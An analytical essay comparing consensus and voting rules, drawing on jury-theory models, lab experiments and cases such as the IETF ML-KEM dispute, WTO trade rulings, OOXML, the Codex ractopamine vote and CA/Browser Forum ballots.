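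The complaint that consensus favors those who benefit from inaction is strongest when a technology can spread without the board's permission. If the board had to approve any new cameras that record drivers, consensus would protect the drivers instead. Voting removes the advantage of inaction only if a simple majority is enough to pass a decision.

Consensus can also favour people who want change, if they are persistent. Supporters can bring back a proposal that fails to win agreement, and opponents have to turn up each time to stop it. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin has said that Ethereum, which makes decisions by rough consensus, lacks a mechanism for "conclusively rejecting things". Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, quotes him in an essay for a16z crypto, part of a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency projects. Hall thinks a vote helps a group treat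 a question as closed, though the losing side can ask for another vote.

### Talking first and voting afterwards

People often credit consensus with benefits that come from discussion. Hall says that participants may well learn something and change their minds when they deliberate, but they could do that and then vote. A group that wants broad agreement can also vote and require a supermajority or even unanimity. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees a large collection of open-source software, has long discussed important decisions and then held formal votes on them.

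The usual objection to voting, which Resnick makes, is that people listen less when they know they can win the vote. Hall does not test this claim in his essay, and he notes that there is little quantitative research on rough consensus. A high threshold should reduce the problem, because a side that has 7 votes and needs 9 has to listen to other members to win two more. Hall thinks groups whose members trust one another and agree quickly may do better without voting, because it can encourage factions, but that large or chaotic groups need it to measure opinion and end arguments.

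### Who decided?

A counted vote shows who decided. Under rough consensus, a chair announces that the group agrees, and a16z crypto's essay warns that a few powerful people may be able to announce agreement that doesn't exist. The IETF's dispute over ML-KEM is the most thorough recent test of this criticism.

Many supporters in the TLS working group had customers or regulators who wanted ML-KEM without the older method as a second layer. The US National Security Agency (NSA), for example, requires the strongest version of ML-KEM for national security systems, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Standards bodies for mobile networks and wifi wanted a stable document to refer to. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Viktor Dukhovni argued that publication would only tell people who chose to use ML-KEM alone how to do so.

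The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein led the opposition. In *WG Last Call* (2026), he argued that new post-quantum software will contain bugs, that keeping the older layer adds almost no overhead, and that readers will take any published IETF document as an endorsement. He also pointed out that some supporters expected only the NSA to use the method, while another called it the obvious choice for high performance. Nadim Kobeissi objected that the method gave up a useful property of two-layer connections, that they stay secure if one layer fails.

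The chairs asked the group for its views four times:

| Call | Evidence on the balance of opinion | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, on adopting the draft as group work | 23 in favour, 6 against, 1 ambivalent, by the responsible area director's count | Chairs declared consensus to adopt |
| November 2025, on publishing it | Most common view was to publish unchanged; a significant number wanted changes; a few opposed any publication | Chairs found no consensus |
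| Early 2026, on publishing it | 21 in favour and 22 against, by Bernstein's count | A further call |
| June to July 2026, on publishing it | "Roughly 7/10" in favour among established participants and experts, by the chairs' estimate | Chairs declared rough consensus |

Area directors supervise the working groups, and Bernstein says that this director's numbers were slightly wrong. The description of the November call comes from the chairs' own ruling, which Salowey (2025) posted to the group in *WG Last Call*. The November call is a clear case of consensus stopping what the largest number of people wanted. The chairs asked the author to add text about reasons to prefer two layers, and then held another call.

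Bernstein challenged the first ruling almost at once, but his complaint took more than a year to reach the top of the appeals process. In *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus*, Bernstein (2026) says that the chairs gave no basis for finding consensus when they announced it. In October 2025 the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF documents, denied his appeal without ruling on the consensus question and told him to refile with the area directors in the proper form (*Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, 2025). He did, and appealed again after the area director refused to handle it. The IESG (2025) then decided that the only remaining question was whether the chairs had appropriately called rough consensus. It sent that question to the same area director, who by Bernstein's account agreed with the chairs within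 hours.

The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) denied the last appeal on 30 June 2026. *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* quotes a clarification in which the IAB explained that it had not found the chairs' ruling to be outside the discretion that IETF rules give them. This is much narrower than a finding that the group had agreed.

After the July ruling, a European Commission official, Fabiana Da Pieve, asked the chairs for their numbers and their method of weighing responses. Salowey replied that the emails were public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis", according to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*. Outsiders knew who had made the decision but could not check how they had reached it, which is a serious weakness in a body that claims to weigh reasons instead of votes.

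It is less clear that a vote would have done better. In November 2025 the group had three camps, so the result could have depended on which question the chairs put to a vote. A few months later, on Bernstein's figures, publication would have failed by one vote, and by July more people supported it than opposed it. Bernstein doesn't want a vote. He complains that the chairs replaced consensus with something close to majority voting, and he wants them to define consensus and apply it.

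Even a large majority would not have proved that ML-KEM is safe to use alone. That question has a right answer, but Condorcet's arithmetic helps little if most supporters rely on the same US government competition that selected the method. Anthropic has disclosed mathematical results that raise theoretical questions about the family of methods to which ML-KEM belongs, but iTnews reports that an independent panel of cryptographers said the attack falls far short of breaking current standards. The September 2026 copy of the specification, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026), was still a draft, and its label means that the IETF has made no statement about the method's suitability.

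### Packing, strength of feeling and the list of voters

A side can win a vote by bringing in more voters, as critics accused Microsoft of doing over a document-format standard. This is the main practical objection to voting, but the TLS dispute shows that consensus does not prevent the problem. In July 2026, in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Andrew Lee urged readers of a cryptography mailing list to weigh in, telling them that "the vote closes July 8". Another participant complained of "room packing" and admitted to being part of it. Paul Wouters, who had been the area director in the dispute, compared Lee's appeal to "ballot stuffing", although the IETF does not decide by vote.

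A chair can discount the recruits, as Resnick advises, but must then choose whose views count. That is how the TLS chairs ended up reporting a fraction that nobody could reproduce. With a fixed list of voters, that choice is made before a dispute starts. Anyone who wanted to pack the camera board would have to do it when its 12 members are appointed.

Voting also doesn't account for how much people care. If the seven supporters of a proposal each gain 1 unit and the five opponents each lose 3, a majority vote adopts it at a net loss of 8. Hall counts this in favour of rough consensus, where people who care more can take a larger part in the discussion. But how much people say also depends on their confidence and free time, and a company can pay an employee to take part. The stricter thresholds that Buchanan and Tullock recommend for seriously harmful decisions would prevent the worst cases.

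A vote needs an agreed list of voters, which many bodies, including the IETF, lack. Hall sees some value in leaving the list open, because a fixed one may leave out people the body needs. But he warns that gatekeepers can use the vagueness to pretend that more people have a say than really do.

Boards with fixed seats do have a list, but somebody had to choose who is on it, and under majority rule that choice can decide later votes. If the camera board had 5 community members and 5 company members instead of 7 and 3, the same opinions would defeat the limit by 7 to 5. Under consensus the change would make no difference, because one company member could already block the limit. A board that moves from consensus to voting should therefore expect its members to argue much harder about who gets the seats.

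## The view that discussion and power matter more than the formal rule

Some economists and political scientists doubt that a board's rule has a large effect on what it decides, which the cases for consensus and for voting both assume. Economists who study discussion argue that members who can talk freely first may reach the same decision whether they need 7 votes or 11. Political scientists who study power argue that a member who can leave, or who writes the proposals, gets much of what it wants under any rule, even one that gives everybody an equal veto. If the economists are right, the camera board need not spend long choosing its voting threshold, and if the political scientists are right, it should pay more attention to who owns the cameras.

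### How a unanimous jury can convict the innocent

The economists' case grew partly out of a result about jurors who cannot talk to each other. In 1998 the theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed that requiring unanimity can make wrongful convictions more common if jurors think carefully about when their votes matter. The usual defence of unanimity is that one doubtful juror can prevent such a conviction.

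Suppose a jury of 12 must be unanimous to convict, and each juror sees one piece of evidence that nobody else sees. Each piece points the right way 70% of the time. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent at the start, and every juror wants to convict if guilt is more likely than not. If all the jurors vote the way their own evidence points, the jury will convict about one in two million innocent defendants.

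However, a juror whose evidence points to innocence can reason that their vote changes the verdict only if the other 11 vote to convict, because otherwise the defendant goes free anyway. If the other 11 are all voting on their evidence, the odds of guilt in that situation are about 4,800 to 1, so the juror should ignore their own evidence and vote to convict.

If all the jurors always voted to convict, their votes would carry no information about the evidence, and each would have reason to rely on their own evidence again. In the stable pattern, jurors with evidence of guilt always vote to convict, and those with evidence of innocence vote to convict about 82% of the time. A jury that must be unanimous then convicts 21% of innocent defendants and acquits 48% of guilty ones. If 7 votes are enough to convict, jurors have no reason to vote against their evidence, and the jury convicts 4% of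 innocent defendants and acquits 12% of guilty ones. Adding jurors doesn't solve the problem with unanimity, since the share of innocent defendants convicted levels off at about 23%.

Requiring unanimity can lead juries to convict fewer innocent people, though. If these jurors want to be 90% sure of guilt, a jury that must be unanimous convicts about 0.5% of innocent defendants, while one that needs 8 votes, the best threshold for such jurors, convicts just under 1%. But the jury that must be unanimous also acquits 86% of guilty defendants, compared with 28% when 8 votes are enough.

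A doubtful member of a board that requires unanimity might likewise reason that if the other 11 are in favour, they probably know something the member doesn't. The board then loses that member's doubt, even though nobody pressured them.

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in the laboratory with groups of three and six. As the theory predicted, a large fraction of participants under unanimity voted to convict when their private information pointed to innocence. But the theory was more accurate about individual votes than about group decisions.

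### What changes when members can talk

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors don't share what they know, and a single vote to acquit frees the defendant. Peter Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), changes these assumptions by allowing discussion or mistrials. If a split jury leads to a mistrial, a juror's vote also matters when the other 11 vote to acquit, because one vote to convict would prevent the acquittal. A juror with evidence of innocence should think this case more likely than one in which the other 11 vote to convict, and so has good reason to vote honestly. Coughlan identifies general conditions under which honest voting is stable, and shows that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

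In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) reached a broader result about discussion. In one of their examples, four jurors each have evidence that is right three times in four. Jurors 1 and 2 want to convict if the chance of guilt is above 40%, and jurors 3 and 4 if it is above 60%. Suppose the jurors want a conviction whenever at least two of the first three have evidence of guilt.

If two votes are enough to convict, the jurors can do this without talking, with the first three voting on their evidence and juror 4 always voting to acquit. If conviction takes three votes, juror 4 would always have to vote to convict, but will not do so because the evidence is sometimes too weak. When juror 4 has evidence of innocence and the other three split two to one for conviction, the evidence is evenly divided. The chance of guilt is then 50%, and juror 4 will vote to convict only if it is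 more than 60%.

Discussion solves the problem. Suppose the jurors report their evidence to a neutral mediator, who tells all four to convict if at least two of the first three report evidence of guilt, and otherwise tells all four to acquit. The chance of guilt is at least 64% when juror 4 hears "convict", even if juror 4's own evidence points to innocence, and at most 36% when juror 4 hears "acquit". Juror 4 is willing to follow the advice either way, so the three-vote rule now produces the same verdicts as the two-vote rule.

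The same reasoning applies to any board. Members pool what they know, settle on a result and all vote for it. One member who votes differently changes nothing as long as the rule lets the board act, or refuse to act, over one dissenter. A different threshold also gives members no new reason to lie in the discussion, because the benefit of a lie depends on how the group uses the information, not on how many votes it then needs. Gerardi and Yariv proved that, once members can talk, every threshold from two votes to one short of unanimity allows exactly the same set of stable results. For the camera board, those thresholds run from 2 votes to 11.

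The result requires only one round of public statements and no mediator, although a member may then vote for something they dislike because their vote alone can't stop it. It also extends to choices among several options, as long as the rule gives no single member a veto.

However, two boards with the same possible results need not pick the same one. A board that needs 11 votes may expect to do nothing, while a board that needs 7 may expect to act, and both expectations can be self-fulfilling.

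Yariv and another economist, Jacob Goeree, later tested the effect of discussion in a series of experiments. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011), groups decided by simple majority, a two-thirds majority or unanimity. The experiments also varied how closely participants' interests matched, from identical to conflicting. Only some groups could talk before voting.

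Without discussion, the three rules led to significantly different results, in the directions that theory predicts. Discussion significantly reduced these differences and led to better decisions throughout. Participants sent their messages to the whole group, consistently revealed their private information, and usually chose the option that the messages supported.

That is good evidence that people talk more honestly than a cynic would expect. But the differences between the rules shrank and may not have disappeared, and the participants lost nothing by talking. They also answered to nobody outside the room, whereas a company may have told its representative on a board not to share some of what they know.

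### Unequal power behind equal votes

The formal rule can matter less because of discussion when members are honest with each other, or because of power when they are bargaining. The best-known account of the effect of power is about trade.

*Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) points out that the WTO's predecessor, the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), mentioned only voting, not consensus. Its members moved towards consensus anyway. The WTO's own agreement allows a vote when members cannot reach consensus, but in practice consensus dominates. Both systems formally give each government the same weight, so a small country should be able to refuse a bad deal as easily as the United States can.

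Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power*, distinguishes two kinds of bargaining in trade talks. In law-based bargaining, governments rely on the rules alone, and consensus produces deals that leave nobody worse off and share the gains roughly equally. In power-based bargaining, governments use leverage from outside the rules, such as access to a large market. This adds an invisible weighting to a process that looks equal, and the resulting deals can be lopsided and may leave some countries worse off. Steinberg found that governments had opened rounds of trade talks with law-based bargaining but used power-based bargaining in the closing stage, which produces binding law.

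The European Community and the United States also dominated the agenda. For much of GATT's history, a few large economies settled the main terms among themselves and then finished the deals in small meetings. Other members could object to the text but had less influence over its contents.

Steinberg thinks powerful governments kept the consensus rule because it gave them information. If every country must be able to live with a deal, each has reason to reveal what it can and cannot accept, and the governments that write the agenda can use that information. He calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy" because it respects the principle that states are equal while allowing for their unequal power.

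A powerful member can also threaten to leave. When the WTO was created, the United States and the European Community joined it and withdrew from the 1947 treaty. A developing country could refuse the new package, but it would then have been left in a treaty without the two largest markets.

Buchanan and Tullock's argument that a veto protects members from losses is incomplete. A veto protects a member only from proposals that are worse for it than the default, and a member strong enough to leave can make the default worse for everyone else. A country can then freely agree to a deal and still end up worse off than before the talks began.

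The camera board could face the same problem. Suppose one of its three companies owns 80% of the cameras and threatens to run them separately if the limit on records is shorter than a year. Under majority rule, the seven community members can pass a 30-day limit, but it may apply to only a fifth of the cameras. Consensus would let them block the company's preferred limit, but the company would leave. The company's threat constrains them far more than the decision rule does, unless the law requires every camera owner to obey the board.

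However, the United States failed to secure a renewal of the WTO's promise not to tax electronic transmissions, reportedly because Brazil blocked the text. Steinberg's account is best at explaining how strong members shape the deals that pass. The formal rule still gives weaker members some power to block a deal if they can accept the consequences.

Pressure can also make a unanimous decision less trustworthy than a divided one. *When Consensus Acquits* describes the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, as acquitting a defendant when its judges voted unanimously to convict. Unanimity is strong evidence of guilt if each judge decides independently. But if somebody may have bribed or threatened the judges, a unanimous vote could come from either a captured court or an honest court with overwhelming evidence. A dissent suggests that at least one judge was free to disagree.

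### The vote that never happens

A rule can shape a decision even if nobody uses it. If a board can fall back on a vote, members can estimate during the discussion who would win, and they have little reason to accept a compromise that is worse for them than losing the vote.

Suppose the camera board is now discussing how long to keep records, and three groups want different things:

- The community members want 30 days.
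- The government members want 90 days, and would vote for that but not for anything shorter.
- The companies want no limit, but could accept a year without much trouble.

Suppose too that a contested vote would cause enough bad feeling that each member would move up to 15 days from the expected result to avoid it. What they can agree on depends on what happens if the talks fail:

| If the talks fail | Result without agreement | Compromises that everybody would accept |
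|---|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | 30 days, with 7 votes | 30 to 45 days |
| Two-thirds vote | 90 days, with 9 votes | 75 to 105 days |
| No vote | No limit | A year or more |

The fallback rule changed the limit from about a month to a year, but the minutes could look the same in all three cases, with a long discussion, a compromise and a chair who records consensus without a vote. So if a board almost never votes, that is weak evidence that voting rules don't matter.

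The threat of a vote affects negotiations only if members believe that somebody would call one. On paper, the WTO's many smaller members could sometimes outvote its largest ones. If nobody expects them to try, perhaps because a large economy that lost might ignore the result, the threat has little influence on the talks. It is more credible on a board whose members would accept losing a vote.

A credible vote can also weaken discussion. If the seven community members are sure of winning, they can sit through the discussion without engaging and wait for it to fail. Resnick makes this complaint about voting, and it still applies when the vote is only a fallback. Letting the chair decide when to allow a vote, as W3C does, reduces the temptation.

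### Where the rule starts to matter again

Gerardi and Yariv show how their own result can fail, using a 12-person jury in which nine members want to acquit, three want to convict, and no one has private information. Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies. If all 12 expect each other to vote to convict, no single member can change the verdict by switching, so even a conviction that nine members oppose is stable. But that requires the nine to vote against their own preference just because everyone else is voting to convict. If members instead vote for what they want, the jury convicts when the rule requires three or fewer votes to convict and acquits when it requires more.

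To rule out such strange cases, Gerardi and Yariv add the assumption that the other members could know something that would change any member's mind. They think jury selection roughly ensures this, because it is meant to exclude people who have already decided. Multi-stakeholder boards do nearly the opposite, choosing members because they speak for a particular interest. The theorem fits the camera board when the board is asking whether 30 days is long enough to settle toll disputes. It fits much less well when everybody knows the answer and the board must decide who should bear the cost.

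Discussion also takes time, which members may not want to spend. Puca, Saral and Sepe (2023) tested this in *The Value of Consensus* with 485 people in a laboratory in Rome. Groups of five guessed which of two boxes they were drawing balls from. One box held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held three red and seven blue. Each member privately saw one ball, and members could then agree to open an online chat before voting. A correct answer earned every member 100 points and a wrong one earned nothing. Chatting was free for some groups, while in others each member lost 20 or 60 points per minute of chat.

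Each group used one of three rules. Under simple majority, three votes decided the group's answer. Under unanimity with a default, the answer was blue unless all five members voted for red. Under the third rule, which Puca and colleagues call consensus unanimity, all five had to vote for the same box, and if they failed to agree, each member earned 1 point.

| Cost of talking | Rule | Groups that talked | Groups that chose the box their evidence favoured | Groups with no decision |
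|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Simple majority | 100% | 96% | None |
| Free | Unanimity with a default | 90% | 86% | None |
| Free | Unanimity for either box | 100% | 94% | 1% |
| 20 points a minute | Simple majority | 48% | 76% | None |
| 20 points a minute | Unanimity with a default | 33% | 77% | None |
| 20 points a minute | Unanimity for either box | 99% | 83% | 8% |
| 60 points a minute | Simple majority | 53% | 87% | None |
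| 60 points a minute | Unanimity with a default | 7% | 71% | None |
| 60 points a minute | Unanimity for either box | 100% | 81% | 16% |

When talking was free, the rules gave similar results, except that unanimity with a default did somewhat worse. When talking cost money, most groups with a default stopped talking, while groups that needed unanimity for either box almost always kept going but ended in disagreement more often. Counting a missing decision as a failure, Puca and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these groups and the majority groups when talking cost money. Counting only completed decisions, the groups that needed unanimity for either box did better, though not significantly in later rounds where one member had better information than the rest.

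Much of the difference came from the rules for talking, which Puca and colleagues tied to the voting rules. Under majority rule, three members had to agree to open or close the chat. With a default, all five had to agree to open it, and any one could close it. Under unanimity for either box, any one member could open it, and all five had to agree to close it. A board could adopt that last chat rule and still vote by majority, for example by keeping a discussion open as long as any member has something new to add. The experiment therefore supports protecting discussion more clearly than it supports giving every member a veto.

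*Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that keeps gathering evidence until enough members want to stop. In the model, impatient members can cut the process short more easily under majority rule than under a supermajority, and stricter rules lead to longer discussion and more accurate decisions. But in a balanced committee, every member would rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop than require unanimity to stop.

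Unanimity falls outside the theorem even when discussion is free, because one member can still refuse at the end. A proposal can pass only if each member prefers it to the default, given what the discussion has revealed to them. This rules out some results that an 11-vote rule allows, and it may also damage the discussion. A member with a veto can exaggerate the case for a proposal and still stop it later if the others reveal something alarming. Feddersen and David Austen-Smith found that a three-person committee shares more information and makes fewer errors under majority rule than under unanimity. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen's view that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

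The Rome experiment gives the opposite impression when a group must be unanimous to give either answer, which suggests that the default matters as much as the number of votes. Both unanimity rules required all five votes, but under one of them a group that disagreed still gave an answer, the blue box. In the rounds with a better-informed member and the highest cost of talking, groups with that default were wrong 46% of the time, compared with 15% for groups that needed unanimity for either box. However, the groups with the lower error rate also had more generous rules for talking.

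The companies on the camera board benefit from the default, unlike the five members in the experiment, who all won or lost together. Discussion may convince the companies that 30 days is long enough to settle every toll dispute, and they may admit it. But if old records are worth money to them, they can still refuse a limit wherever the rule lets them.

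## Cases where the decision rule changed the result, and one where it did not

Some bodies publish exact tallies of their disputed votes, so anyone can apply a different rule to the same votes. Members might have voted or bargained differently under that rule, but the tallies at least show how much the choice of rule could have affected the result.

### A file format that failed and then passed

In December 2006 the industry association Ecma International submitted Office Open XML, Microsoft's format for documents and spreadsheets, to ISO and IEC for approval as an international standard. Microsoft could use its format without their approval, but a rival, the Open Document Format, already had ISO approval, and Massachusetts had adopted it in 2005. Internet News' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008) said ISO approval would probably help Microsoft win public-sector contracts.

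Ecma used a fast track, in which national standards bodies vote on a finished draft instead of writing one together. To pass, the draft needed at least two thirds of the votes from the 41 countries participating in the relevant committee to be positive, and no more than a quarter of the votes from all countries to be negative. Abstentions did not count.

When the ballot closed in September 2007, the draft failed both tests. Only 53% of the participating countries' votes were positive, and 26% of all votes were negative, according to the ISO announcement in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). The participating countries split 17 to 15, with 9 abstaining. Microsoft instead cited the support of 51 countries, or 74% of those voting yes or no.

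The draft survived the failed vote because the rules allowed a meeting on the objections and then gave countries 30 days to change their votes. The countries had sent in 3,500 comments, which the organisers reduced to just over 1,000 separate issues. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008, discussed the issues that mattered most to them and settled the rest by voting (ISO, 2008). By the end of March, the participating countries had voted 24 to 8 in favour, again with 9 abstaining. Updegrove (2008), a lawyer who followed the process closely, published the full count, in which 10 of the 71 votes from all countries were negative.

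| Rule applied to the participating countries | September 2007 (17 to 15, 9 abstaining) | March 2008 (24 to 8, 9 abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes cast | Passes | Passes |
| Two thirds of votes cast, the rule in force | Fails, 53% | Passes, 75% |
| Two thirds of all 41 participating countries | Fails, 41% | Fails, 59% |
| No sustained objection | Fails | Fails |

A simple majority would have made the format an international standard in September 2007, before any of the comments had been dealt with. The two-thirds rule forced seven more months of work, though how much this improved the text is disputed. Microsoft said experts had "greatly improved" it, while Updegrove thought the whole process had been far too rushed. The 2007 column probably overstates the opposition, because several countries voted no with comments, and a no vote was the surest way to get comments taken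 seriously. If a simple majority had been enough, some of them might have negotiated earlier.

Eleven countries became participating members in the weeks before the first ballot closed, and critics suspected that Microsoft had packed the vote. According to the list of votes in BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008), eight of the 11 voted yes in the final ballot in 2008, two voted no and one abstained. Without them, the standard would still have passed by 16 votes to 6, or 73%.

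Decisions inside the national bodies may have mattered more. Norway was one of ten countries that switched to yes from a no or an abstention, and its technical committee then protested to ISO that the vote did not reflect the committee's views. Without Norway's vote, the count would have been 23 to 8, or 74%, enough for a two-thirds rule but not for a three-quarters rule. Australia had abstained in 2007 because its members could not agree on a position. Each national vote therefore depended on the national body's own decision rule, which ISO did not control.

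Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed the approval of OOXML. An appeal needed the support of two thirds of the members of ISO's and IEC's technical boards to go ahead, and none of the four got it, according to the official statement in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). A two-thirds rule had helped the format's opponents in 2007, when OOXML needed that much support to become a standard, but it worked against them after the second ballot, when their appeals needed it.

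### Two votes on a livestock drug

The ISO format gained support between its two ballots. In a dispute over the drug ractopamine, hardly anyone changed position, and the result depended on whether a vote was held.

Farmers feed ractopamine to pigs and cattle to make the meat leaner. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization (WHO) set up in 1963 to write food standards, considered a proposal for a maximum level of ractopamine residue in meat. Codex normally decides by consensus. A maximum would allow some residue. The main supporters were countries that exported the meat, and the opponents wanted no residue at all. The European Union had prohibited growth promoters, and imports of meat from animals treated with them, since 1996. China, India and Russia also opposed the proposal, according to the Council of the EU's *Ractopamine*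 (2012).

WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports that a panel of independent experts had concluded that the proposed ractopamine levels would not affect human health. The proposal still stalled for years, which suited countries that banned the drug. Food Safety News' *Codex Votes 69-67 to Advance Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that WTO agreements presume a national food rule complies if it follows Codex, so a Codex limit would make a total ban much easier to challenge at the WTO.

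Codex had tried an informal group to find a compromise. At the 2011 session the EU said the group had begun well but its work had not always been transparent or neutral, according to the session report of the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2011). The United States then asked for a vote. Taiwan Thinktank's *Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate* (2012) reports that members agreed, by 64 to 54, to hold a secret ballot on whether to vote on the limits. Members decided against voting in that ballot, so there was still no standard.

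A year later in Rome, they held three votes, which USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records:

- 92 to 41 in favour of a secret ballot
- 68 to 64 in favour of voting on the limits
- 69 to 67 in favour of adopting them, with 7 abstentions

After repeated attempts to reach consensus had failed, the proposal passed in the last vote by 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have been tied. The proposal would have failed under a two-thirds rule (91 votes needed) or a majority rule that counted abstentions (72 needed).

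The second vote matters as much as the third. Codex could fall back on voting in both 2011 and 2012, but a narrow majority was willing to do so only in 2012. If a simple majority can decide that consensus has failed, the body works by consensus only as long as a majority wants it to.

The losing side objected to the method as much as to the limits. 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) quotes the EU as saying that standards meant to apply everywhere "need to be universally accepted". HealthforAnimals, the trade body for makers of animal medicines, welcomed the result in *Codex Alimentarius Breaks Deadlock on Veterinary Medicines* (2012) and noted that the rules provided for a vote when consensus was out of reach. Both points are fair. The two-vote margin adds nothing to the experts' evidence on safety, since delegations were also deciding whether their own bans should be open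 to legal challenge. But if every importer with a ban had a veto, Codex could never set a limit that any of them disliked, whatever the evidence.

### Two treaties that changed rooms

The Codex standard passed by simple majority and would probably have failed under another rule. A few states could block two arms treaties only because adoption required consensus, and any kind of vote would have been enough to pass them. Supporters then took each text to the UN General Assembly, where it passed by a very large margin.

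The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that decides by consensus, spent more than two years on a treaty to ban nuclear test explosions. India blocked the treaty in August 1996, objecting that it did not commit the nuclear powers to a timetable for giving up their weapons. Australia then put the text before the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting no.

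The Arms Trade Treaty sets conditions on the international sale of conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. The United States had agreed to negotiate only if decisions were made by consensus. A first conference ended without a treaty in July 2012, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at the end of a second one in March 2013. On 2 April, the UN General Assembly put the text to a vote and adopted it by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions and the same three countries opposed.

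About 98% of the states voting yes or no supported each treaty. Even if abstentions had counted as opposition, the Arms Trade Treaty would have had 86% support. The choice between a simple majority and two thirds decided the ractopamine case but would have made no difference for these treaties.

Moving the text changed less for the test ban than one would expect from the vote tally. The treaty takes effect only after 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. India could no longer block the text, but it could still keep the treaty from taking effect, and a quarter of a century later the treaty was still not in force. The Arms Trade Treaty needed only 50 ratifications from any states, and it took effect in December 2014. Each treaty's ratification requirement was in effect a second decision rule, and for the test ban that rule was close to unanimity.

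Consensus also shaped the text the General Assembly voted on. The Arms Trade Treaty covers ammunition less strictly than weapons, partly because the United States opposed full controls and the negotiators needed its agreement. If everyone had expected a majority vote from the start, the text might have been tougher and the United States might have voted against it. The 154 to 3 vote was for a compromise that the consensus rule had helped produce. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons must similarly weigh a tougher text against the possible loss of some countries' support when deciding whether to leave talks that work by consensus.

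### Trade rulings under two defaults

When the WTO replaced the 1947 GATT in 1995, governments reversed the default for rulings on trade disputes. Under the GATT, an expert panel's ruling on a dispute between governments became binding only if the members adopted it by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Losing governments often let rulings through anyway, perhaps because they expected to win one some day and would want the same courtesy, but they could block rulings in the cases that mattered most to them.

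The European Community's banana import rules favoured fruit from former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Several Latin American exporters complained, and panels found against the Community in 1993 and 1994. The Community blocked both reports, and neither was ever adopted.

Under the WTO's reversed consensus rule, these reports are adopted unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject them, so adoption is almost automatic. Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the United States brought a new case against the Community's banana rules under this system. They won, and the Community could not stop the WTO from adopting the ruling in September 1997. The defendant and the main complaint were largely the same as before, and the balance of opinion among the members had little effect under either rule. The outcome changed because blocking a ruling, rather than adopting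 it, now required everyone's agreement.

Losing governments could now appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges, but WTO members still appointed those judges by ordinary consensus, not reversed consensus. The United States complained for years that the judges were exceeding their authority and creating obligations that governments had never accepted. From 2017 it blocked appointments to fill vacancies. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving one judge when three are needed to hear an appeal.

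The loss of the Appellate Body's judges brought back much of the old veto. WTO members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can block the report by appealing to a body that has no judges to hear the case. A large majority of members has repeatedly backed a proposal to start filling the seats, and the Appellate Body would presumably be working if that decision needed only a majority or two-thirds vote.

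The same thing could happen on the camera board. Suppose it adopts reversed consensus for penalties, so that a penalty for keeping records too long stands unless all 12 members agree to cancel it. If the board also needs ordinary consensus to appoint the inspector who proposes penalties, the companies can block every appointment, and no penalties will be proposed.

### Web certificates, where the vote hardly mattered

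In all these disputes, a different rule would have changed the result, at least temporarily. The clearest contrast is the CA/Browser Forum, which writes security rules for websites.

When someone opens a secure website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a small file that helps to prove the site is genuine. Companies called certificate issuers sell certificates or give them away. A browser accepts only certificates from issuers on its maker's approved list, so an issuer loses most of its business if Apple or Google removes it.

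Certificate issuers and browser makers meet in the CA/Browser Forum, which decides by a version of group majorities. Its *Bylaws* require a proposal to win two thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by makers of browsers and other software that relies on certificates. Abstentions do not count. Website owners can follow the discussion but have no vote. The Forum describes itself as a voluntary gathering with "no regulatory or industry powers".

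Both groups have argued for years over how long a certificate should last. If a domain changes hands, the previous owner may still hold a valid certificate for it and could impersonate the site. Long lifetimes also make it slower to retire broken cryptography. Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals, which are a nuisance for sites that have not automated them.

| Ballot | Proposal | Issuers | Browser and software makers | Result |
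|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Cut the maximum lifetime from 825 days to 398 | 11 to 20, 2 abstaining | 7 to 0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | Put 398 days and other browser requirements into the shared rules | 15 to 4, 1 abstaining | 5 to 0, 1 abstaining | Passed |
| April 2025 | Cut the maximum from 398 days to 47 by March 2029 | 25 to 0, 5 abstaining | 4 to 0 | Passed |

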